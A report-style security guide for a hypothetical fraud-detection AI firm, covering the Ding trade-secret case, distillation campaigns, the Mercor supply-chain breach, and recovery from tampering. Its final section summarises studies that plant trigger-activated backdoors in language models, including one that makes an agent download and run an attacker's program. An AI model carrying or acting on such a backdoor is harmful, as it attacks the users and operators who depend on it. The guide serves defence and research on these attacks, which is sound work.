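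In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn Ding's convictions for theft of trade secrets, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he overturned the economic espionage convictions and acquitted Ding of those charges. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets does not. Chhabria found that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" months after the uploads, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports.

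Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also fined Ding $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Even with the larger fine, the total is small compared with the decade of work that prosecutors said the documents contained. Another engineer, who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology, received a longer sentence of 46 months, the US Department of Justice reported, although that technology was for military use.

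Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government first used this power in February. The law firm Foley's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are abroad. Sanctions can at least make it harder for those people to raise money.

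Google knew who had taken its documents, and that person lived in the United States, but the case still took nearly three years from the lockout to the sentence. A firm whose thief is anonymous and overseas should expect less from the courts, and should use them mainly to stop other companies from using the model openly.

### When the model itself is dangerous

A stolen model that could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon threatens people who have never dealt with the firm. The owner should contact the government at once, whether or not the law requires a report. Only the owner can give officials test results that show what the model can do, a fingerprint for recognising it, and examples of requests to the model that worry its staff. Intelligence agencies may know who has the weights. The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic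 and Google, according to The Next Web, which links the promise to concerns about distillation.

The firm still has its own copy of the stolen model, and if the danger is hacking, it can use that copy for defence. It could search widely used software for weaknesses and report them to the software's maintainers. The thief can't exploit flaws that have been fixed, so this work is worth starting before anyone has confirmed the theft. The benefit depends on how quickly users install the fixes, which can take months.

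The owner has fewer options when the danger is biological. It can warn the companies that make DNA to order, so that they screen purchases more carefully, and tell health authorities which kinds of threat have become more likely. It has to do this privately, because a detailed public warning would advertise the model's abilities to potential buyers of the stolen weights.

Other companies can help find the copy. Those that host models could check new uploads against the stolen model's fingerprint, and those that rent out AI chips could look for customers running a model of the same size and design. Neither check would find a thief who uses their own machines. The owner should also tell other developers which attacks defeat the stolen model's safeguards, since the same attacks may work on their models. The owner may hesitate to reveal these weaknesses to competitors, but the thief probably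 knows them already.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

One reason to expect a stolen model to lose its value quickly is the pace of progress. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months or so, as they did until 2023, a competitor could match a $78 million model for under $10 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. At that rate, if it took nearly three years to sentence a thief, as in Ding's case, a competitor could by then build an equivalent with about a sixteenth of the original computing power.

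Freely downloadable models shorten the period further, because nobody needs to steal a general-purpose model once an equally good one is free. A rival who wanted the hypothetical firm's model for its general abilities could probably have downloaded one as good the same day.

But this argument is about commercial value, which depends on what competitors have. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after ten better models exist. The theft stops adding to the danger only when people can easily get the same help elsewhere, or when defences against the weapon improve. A single successful use before then could do permanent harm.

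The damage also depends on how much computing power the thief has. Someone with two rented chips can run one copy of the hypothetical firm's model and will fall behind as it ages. A state or large company with tens of thousands of chips could run thousands of copies of a stolen frontier model, have them work on AI research, and train the model further on new data. Whatever it built this way would still be current six months later, even if the original weights were out of date.

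For most firms, the commercial damage fades within a year or two, but a frontier developer can't safely assume that the harm will fade at all. The fraud-detection knowledge in the hypothetical firm's model will lose value once the bank changes its rules and a replacement model is running, perhaps in three months, but any names and addresses memorised in the weights will stay accurate for much longer.

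## When a model is copied by querying it

A competitor who wants the fraud-detection skills in the hypothetical firm's model can distil it through an ordinary customer account, by training their own model on its answers. This avoids most of the firm's defences because the copier never touches the weight file. Egress limits don't help either. If each answer is one kilobyte, 20,000 answers come to only 20 MB, while the firm sends its customers 6 GB a day.

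### What a copier gets

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own large models that cost less to run. A "teacher" model answers a set of prompts, and a training program adjusts the "student" model's weights to make each successive token of those answers more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar prompts as the teacher would.

Someone who copies a model by querying it gets its behaviour on the kinds of prompts they sent, but not its weights or training data. They also need a fairly good model to start from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that such copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

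Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained on another model's answers gained dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when those answers contained little on those subjects. The copies did not inherit the original model's safeguards.

Copiers also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts and to write practice tasks. The student then learns partly by trial and error, so it can learn to do more than imitate the teacher. This is a reason to doubt US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim, quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), that Chinese firms distilling American models "can never get ahead of us".

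### The campaigns that developers and agencies allege

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It has twice accused Chinese firms of getting around this ban to distil its models, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and again in September. Its figures are minimum counts of exchanges, each made up of a request and an answer.

| Firm | Alleged in February 2026 | Alleged in September 2026 |
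|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Individual accounts often sent modest traffic, even though the totals are huge. The exchanges alleged in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Xiaomi's came from more than 1,500 accounts that averaged about 13 requests a day each, and an enthusiastic hobbyist could easily send more.

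Some of the requests looked like ordinary use because real customers had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. Monitoring SenseTime's accounts would not have revealed those purchases.

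Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They consider distillation the core of these firms' development strategy.

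Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Anthropic's reports don't include the account records behind its attributions. The company also competes with the firms it names and supports the export controls on AI chips that it says distillation undermines. The agencies' advisory contains errors, such as the claim that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September 2025.

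The general accusation has more support than any single detail, because other developers have made it too. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). How much the copying helped is harder to determine. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model.

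China's Ministry of Commerce called US accusations of AI distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, ABC News reported.

### Responding to a suspected campaign

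A firm that suspects copying can respond in five steps, each of which has a cost for honest users.

1. Link the accounts to one operator. Shared payment cards, network addresses, near-identical prompts and synchronised timing all suggest a connection. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The cost is privacy, since the firm has to analyse what customers write. Anthropic is testing a system that finds suspicious patterns across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, reports Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.
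2. Save the evidence. For a contract claim, the firm needs the terms each account accepted, the identity and payment details it gave, and dated samples of prompts and answers. A fingerprint that students inherit, such as PROSE, could help to connect those answers to a rival's model. The firm may have to keep data for longer than it normally would, so it should do this only for suspected accounts and with a lawyer's approval.
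3. Slow the accounts, then ask for proof of identity, then ban those that fail to provide it. The firm should try to find the whole network before banning any of it. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Academics who test models also send thousands of similar prompts, so the firm should let them register for higher limits and give everyone a way to appeal.
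4. Reveal less through the interface. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic stops new accounts that connect through its programming interface from editing the parts of a conversation that precede the reasoning. Developers lose some flexibility, and researchers have less reasoning to study.
5. Share the signals with other developers. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another company's best model. One developer's defences may therefore push a copier towards its competitors. But a shared mistake could lock an innocent customer out of several services at once, so each company should check a warning before acting on it.

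The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This is a bad idea for a firm whose model screens a bank's payments. If the firm wrongly suspected the bank, the bank would unknowingly receive worse answers, which would do more harm than openly refusing its requests.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

The case for calling distillation theft is strongest when the copier uses stolen credit cards or access keys, which is illegal whatever they do with the answers. It is weaker when a customer trains a model on answers they bought. China's Ministry of Commerce calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Critics can add that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling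 Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

US trade secret law permits reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so a copier who opened accounts under false names is in a worse legal position than one who used their own name. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to access information don't break the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling would probably protect an ordinary account holder who breaks the terms of service, but not someone with a stolen key. Copyright protection is as doubtful for a model's answers as for its weights.

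Contract is often the simplest basis for a claim. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to Congress that the accusations by Google, Anthropic and xAI were about breaches of their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a developer may not be able to use it against a company that buys transcripts from someone else.

Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill aimed at foreign actors that copy AI models. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation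 Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing laws are probably too weak against state-linked campaigns, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bipartisan bill would have the government develop guidance on these attacks. As of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

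### Thresholds for a specialised model

Frontier developers have found campaigns of millions of exchanges, but copying one narrow task probably takes far fewer. Suppose the hypothetical firm's model recognises 50 patterns of payment fraud, and a competitor who starts from a good free model needs 200 useful answers about each. If half the answers are too repetitive to be useful, the number of queries needed is

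N = (50 × 200) / 0.5 = 20,000

These inputs are assumptions. With 50 useful answers per pattern, N falls to 5,000, and with 1,000 it rises to 100,000. The firm can measure N by distilling its own model. It trains a free model on 1,000 answers, then 5,000, then 20,000, and tests each version on its evaluation set. N is the smallest number of answers that produces a copy good enough for a customer to buy instead.

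The firm expects its knowledge of fraud to lose most of its value in about three months, so it wants copying to take longer than that. Dividing 20,000 queries by 90 days gives 222 a day. The firm therefore sets these limits for customers whose identity it hasn't verified:

| Fraud-screening queries per day from linked accounts | Response |
|---|---|
| 50 | Software looks for further accounts with the same cards, addresses or prompts |
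| 100 | Staff ask the operator who they are and what they use the answers for |
| 200 | The firm blocks further queries that day |

With a limit of 200 queries a day, copying the task would take 100 days. The limit has to apply to the combined queries of all linked accounts, because 20 accounts making 200 queries each per day would finish in five days. A small business with a busy shop may reach the limit through legitimate use, so staff need to be able to verify the business and raise its limit the same day.

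Query volume is a poor sign of copying by large customers. A bank that screens a million payments a day sends 20,000 queries in half an hour. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the 50 patterns are equally common, each pattern appears once in 50,000 payments, or about 200 times in ten days of normal business. No volume threshold would reveal that the bank was training a model on those examples. The firm has to rely on its contract, which should forbid such training and allow an audit. It could also return only "pass" or "hold" without naming the pattern, but the bank's staff would then have to work out why a payment looked suspicious.

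A customer with 1,000 payments a day would need 27 years to collect the same examples from real payments. To copy the model sooner, they would have to invent suspicious payments, which would push the share of apparent fraud in their traffic far above normal. The firm can phone any customer whose share of suspicious payments rises above 1%, ten times the normal rate. An honest customer who passes that threshold is probably facing a real wave of fraud and will be glad of the call.

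## When training data is stolen, from the firm or from a supplier

Someone who steals the hypothetical firm's training data gets the material its model learned from, while a competitor who distils the model learns how it answers. The thief may not have to break into the firm, because outside companies often collect, clean or label training data and keep copies of it.

### What a thief can learn from training data

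Stolen personal information harms the people it describes. The firm's payment records show whom its customers paid, when and how much. A customer can replace a stolen card number, but not a date of birth or a face.

The theft of licensed or confidential training data harms whoever supplied it. A publisher that sold the firm access to an archive may find the archive free online, and the firm may have promised in the licence to keep the archive secure.

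A thief can also learn how a developer improves its models. Developers buy expert-written tasks, sample answers and grading instructions. Together these show which abilities a developer is working on and what it considers a good answer. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that competitors can replicate a dataset but would find it harder to replicate the method behind it.

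Suppose the firm has a 20-page guide that tells contractors which payments to label as suspicious. A competitor that steals last year's payment records gets data about another company's customers, which goes out of date and which it can't admit to having. If it stole the guide instead, it could label its own customers' payments, and its model would contain no stolen records. If the firm needed ten versions of the guide to get one that worked, the competitor could also start with the tenth. An extortionist would still prefer the records, because the firm's customers would care far more about a leak of those.

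### How an intruder reached Mercor

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In March 2026 an intruder broke into Mercor through software it had downloaded from a public source. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a product to reach its users.

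1. Attackers tampered with Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, used Trivy to check its own releases. The altered scanner could read the passwords that LiteLLM's team used to publish new versions.
3. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public store of software for the Python programming language. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes.
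4. Any computer that installed either version ran a hidden program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.
5. Mercor was among the companies that installed one. The intruder could reach some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and downloaded data.

The first four steps come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which describes the link to Trivy only as likely. The last step comes from Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web dates the malicious release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's date is more reliable and is consistent with Mercor's.

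*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), attributes the attack to three weaknesses. Every step of the release process ran in one shared environment, the publishing passwords in it were long-lived, and the process didn't specify which version of Trivy to use. Specifying a version, which is called pinning, stops a program from fetching a newer copy that nobody has checked. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged server escaped the attack because that package pins its components.

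Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait a while before adopting new versions of other people's software. A company that waited even one day to install LiteLLM updates would have avoided both malicious versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a firm needs a way to approve urgent ones sooner.

### What the attackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, offered Mercor's data for sale on 30 March, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). It isn't clear how the group got the data. Researchers think Lapsus$ works with TeamPCP, which security companies blame for the attack on LiteLLM.

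| Subject | Claims by attackers or in lawsuits | Confirmed by Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 4 TB | The intruder downloaded data; no total given |
| Experts | Social Security numbers, identity documents and interview recordings; more than 40,000 people affected | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers | Customer data | "Very limited" impact |
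| Employees | Employee data | None affected |
| Source code | 939 GB | No public figure |

The 4 TB figure came from Lapsus$, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's own finding. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the group claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that lists 211 GB of candidate records, about 3 TB of video and identity files, and the source code, which add up to 4.15 TB. Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but they can't confirm the total.

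Some of the claims are compatible. Forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million. A company could fairly call that a very limited subset, and those people could still reasonably see the breach as serious.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the intruder obtained any developer's training methods. Mercor (2026) said in its June update that many customers operate on their own platforms, so Mercor held little of their information. Other firms can do the same by having a supplier's staff log in to the firm's system to work, so the supplier never receives the files.

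The attackers had enough time to copy 4 TB. Doing so in six days requires an average speed of about 62 Mbit/s, which an ordinary office connection can manage. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but after the breach it introduced round-the-clock monitoring, which suggests it didn't have this in March.

### What the breach cost Mercor

Meta suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic declined to comment. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship. Dina (2026) likewise wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

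By late April contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*. Beyond the theft, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims. A supplier's breach can therefore draw its clients into arguments about where their data came from, even if the thief took none of that data.

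Mercor's business kept growing. Its annualised revenue was $500 million in September 2025 and passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to a post by its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, cited in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026). In November, Foody announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody, 2026). Part of the money went to employees who sold shares.

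Mercor also says that all frontier labs have increased their work with it since the breach, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach, but investors evidently didn't consider it ruinous. A client therefore has to put its security requirements in the contract rather than assume that fear of losing business will make a supplier careful.

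### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Three months later, Meta had a leak of its own that involved no outside attacker. In April it had announced the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to teach its models how people use computers. The programme's software recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and on-screen content, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Meta's chief technology officer had promised that the company would keep the data "tightly controlled".

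On 22 June Meta told staff in a security notice that any employee could have opened some of the data collected from employees' computers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that the exposed data included private conversations, performance data and the full text of requests to AI systems. Meta paused the programme to investigate and said it had "no indication" that employees had improperly accessed anything. That statement is more reassuring if Meta recorded who opened the files.

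The leak came only about two months after the announcement. Screen recordings are unusually hard to protect because they can contain anything an employee has open, including a colleague's salary or a customer's file. Meta was in effect making a second copy of much of its confidential information, which needed to be protected at least as strictly as the originals.

A firm that wants such data should first name an owner for the data, list who may open it and set a date for deleting it. It can then record 20 volunteers for two weeks and ask someone with an ordinary staff account to try to open the files. This would delay the project by less than a month.

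### Preparing for a theft

The hypothetical firm should keep a register of every delivery to a supplier. Each entry gives the date, the fields included, the customers described, the deletion date and a fingerprint of the files, so that the firm can later match a leaked file to a delivery. The firm can also use the register to see which suppliers to phone when news breaks of an attack like the one on LiteLLM. In that case, the firm could have asked each supplier that afternoon whether they had installed either compromised version.

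Splitting a dataset among suppliers prevents any one of them from losing all of it. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of a breach each year. With one supplier, the firm has a 5% chance of losing the whole dataset. If it divides the data equally among four, the chance that at least one has a breach rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, but the chance that all four have one is only 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The expected share of the data lost is 5% either way.

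Splitting therefore helps most when the whole is worth more than its parts. Half of a labelling guide may be little use to a competitor, but keeping other customers' records safe doesn't help a customer whose records leak. The firm can protect customers better by removing names and any other fields the supplier doesn't need. The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, which they weren't in March, when thousands of companies had installed the same malicious library.

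The firm can tell whose copy leaked by adding traceable records to each delivery. These are invented payments with distinctive combinations of amount, time and reference number, and each supplier gets a different set. If one payment in every thousand is invented, a leaked sample of 3,000 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance of including none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The firm can also give the invented payments known correct labels and use them to test the contractor's accuracy. It must remove the invented payments before training, or its own model will learn from payments that never happened.

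Invented records can also help show that a rival trained on the stolen data. The firm gives the rival's model the beginnings of 40 invented records and asks it to choose each ending from ten equally plausible ones. A model that wasn't trained on the records would get about four right, and 11 or more less than once in 600 tries. But a low score proves little, because models often don't memorise a record that appears only once in their training data.

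Deletion dates limit how much data a thief can take from a supplier. A contractor that receives 100 GB a month will hold 2.4 TB after two years if it deletes nothing, but about 200 GB if it deletes each delivery after 60 days. The firm can't fully verify that the contractor has deleted its backups, which is another reason to let suppliers work on the firm's own platform.

The supplier's contract should cover at least these points:

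- The supplier reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, before it has confirmed what the intruder took.
- It keeps records of who opened the data and gives them to the firm's investigators on request.
- The firm may inspect the supplier's security once a year and after any breach.
- The supplier names its subcontractors and holds them to the same terms.
- The firm may suspend work without penalty during an investigation.

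Mercor's timetable shows why a supplier must notify its clients as soon as it suspects a breach. Mercor emailed its experts in early April to say it was investigating, but didn't tell the affected people what the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. Reviewing stolen files carefully takes time, and the law sets its own deadlines for notifying the people affected, but a client needs to change its passwords on the first day. A small firm that can't get audit rights from a large supplier can ask for a recent report by an independent auditor instead, and send the supplier less data.

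### Working out what a theft exposed

After a theft, the firm first cuts the supplier's access to its systems and changes any passwords or keys the supplier held. It then uses its register to identify which delivery the stolen files came from, because the March delivery might include names that the firm had removed by June. The firm still has the original records, so it can list everyone the stolen version describes, including people identifiable only from a rare combination of details, such as the only pharmacy in a small town. It should also check that nobody has deliberately altered the remaining data, because tampering calls for a different response.

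Next, the hypothetical firm has to decide whether to retire its evaluation sets. If a thief publishes the questions and answers, other developers can train on them, either on purpose or by collecting them from the web with other data. The firm's own next model could learn them the same way, and its score would then partly measure how well it had memorized the answers.

Scores from before the theft are still valid, because those models can't have learned from the leak. For later models, the firm can compare results on the exposed questions with results on a reserve set of similar difficulty that no supplier has seen. Suppose a new model gets 82% of 500 exposed questions right but only 71% of 500 reserve questions. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

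√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.71 × 0.29/500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is about four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation and the firm should stop using the exposed set. To keep its history comparable, it can run a few old models on the reserve set and see how the two scales correspond.

Criminals can also search a fraud model's exposed evaluation set for kinds of fraud that it doesn't cover. The firm should retire the exposed set even if no model has learned the answers, and add tests for the kinds it missed.

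Finally, the firm checks whether the thief could use the stolen data to extract more from its model. Extracting a memorised record usually requires guessing how it begins, but a thief who has part of the record can give the model that part and ask for the rest. For example, if the contractor's copy contained payments without the notes that bank staff had added, a model trained on both might supply the notes.

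The firm can test whether its model has memorised the exposed records by asking it to complete 1,000 of them and 1,000 similar records that were never used for training. If the model correctly completes 30 of the exposed records but only two of the others, it has probably memorised some of them. The firm can leave those records out of the next model's training data and immediately filter them from the current model's answers, though a filter won't help if the thief also has the model's weights.

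### The example firm's 4 TB

The firm and the sizes in this table are invented. The first four rows make up the 4 TB of training data, and the last two are small enough to ignore in the total.

| Data | Before an incident | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records (2.6 TB) | Remove names before sharing; suppliers delete after 60 days | List the customers described; test what the model reveals about them |
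| Licensed text (1.1 TB) | Record each licence's security terms; send none to labelling contractors | Inform the licensor; ask websites to remove copies |
| Labelled fraud cases (0.25 TB) | Divide the 50 fraud patterns between two contractors; plant invented payments | Assume that criminals know the exposed patterns; have banks add other checks |
| Customer support conversations (0.05 TB) | Remove account numbers; delete after a year | Search for passwords that customers typed, and have them changed |
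| Labelling guide and cleaning notes | Show each contractor only its own half, on the firm's platform | Assume that competitors have the exposed half; guard the rest |
| Evaluation sets | Keep a reserve set that no supplier sees | Retire the exposed questions |

Suppose someone now posts 3,000 of the firm's payment records on a forum. Three are invented payments that only the second contractor received, so investigators start with that contractor. If the post had contained no invented payments, they would have suspected the firm's own store, which holds only real payments.

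The register shows that the contractor received two deliveries totaling 200 GB. They contained no names but included the guide's instructions for 25 patterns, which an employee had emailed against the rules. The firm cuts off the contractor within the hour and stops sending it data. The firm can wait for the investigation before deciding whether to end the contract, because a hasty move to another supplier would put another copy of its data with a company it hasn't checked.

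## Recovering when data or weights have been tampered with

Someone who can copy a company's training data can often change it too. Tampering is harder to recover from than destruction. When ransomware locks a model's files, the service stops, so the company knows what it has lost and when. A tampered model keeps working and gets nearly all its answers right, so the company may not notice for months. By then, most of its backups may contain the change.

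### Recovering from destruction

A firm prepares for the destruction of its assets by setting two limits for each one. Recovery time is the longest outage the firm can accept, and acceptable data loss is how much recent work it can tolerate losing, measured in hours or days.

The hypothetical firm can copy its 140 GB of weights back over a 1 Gbit/s link in about 19 minutes, but its 4 TB of training data would take nearly nine hours, so it could serve customers again well before it could resume training. If it saves training checkpoints weekly, it could lose up to seven days of work. Staff should time a real restoration, because finding the key to an encrypted backup can take longer than copying the file.

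Even if paying a ransom brought the files back, the firm would still have to check them for changes, because the attacker had control of them.

### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment up to 2025 on how much poisoned data an attacker needs, run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the model's input. In this case, the behaviour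 was writing gibberish.

The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its output was. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

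The result also applies to companies that only adapt an existing model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model. Anthropic cautions that larger models and more harmful behaviours might not follow the same pattern, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

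*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could get text into web-based training data through public discussion features on other people's sites. It also provides a way to estimate how much of that text would survive the developer's filtering.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was a type of file path that a user might naturally mention, the largest model (4 billion parameters) downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1%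 for the smallest (0.6 billion). The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

But Hu and colleagues used far more poisoned documents than the earlier study, about 500,000 by their figures, or 0.1% of the data. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent misbehaved on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, but even 500,000 is a very small share of the data.

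### Why inspecting the data isn't enough

Suppose each of the hypothetical firm's labelled fraud cases takes up 5 kilobytes, so its 0.25 TB holds 50 million cases, and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 cases chosen at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing even one poisoned case.

Software can check every record. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for poisoned training data includes a scan that checks for unusual labels or shifts in the data's overall distribution, and flags records with an anomaly score above 0.85 as suspicious. This scan could catch gibberish, but it would probably miss the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' study, which consisted of ordinary-looking documents that stated the trigger and the command as fact.

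For recovery, a firm has to use the framework's general guidance, which recommends removing the poisoned data, returning to a secure version of the model and trying to reproduce the attack. Each step requires knowing which data went into which model.

### Hashes, signatures and a training log

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. The hypothetical firm can divide its 4 TB of training data into 4,000 files and keep a list of their hashes, which takes up only 128 kilobytes. If it recalculates the hashes every week, a mismatch shows which file changed and in which week. Comparing that file with its backup then shows which records changed.

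An intruder who can edit both the data and its list of hashes can make them match again. The firm therefore signs the list with a private key kept off its production systems, so the intruder can't produce a valid signature for an altered list. RAND's checklist recommends hashes and digital signatures for model weights too, with regular checks. The December announcement about weaknesses in current cryptography is a good reason to re-sign old records with a post-quantum algorithm, so that nobody can later forge a signature on an altered checkpoint.

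A valid signature shows that the firm approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a supplier delivered poisoned records and the firm signed them on arrival, every later check will pass. The firm also needs a log that connects each checkpoint to whatever produced it. Each entry should contain:

- the hash of the checkpoint and of the one that training continued from
- the hashes of the data files the model read in between, and where each file came from
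- the version of the training code and its settings
- the date, and who started the run.

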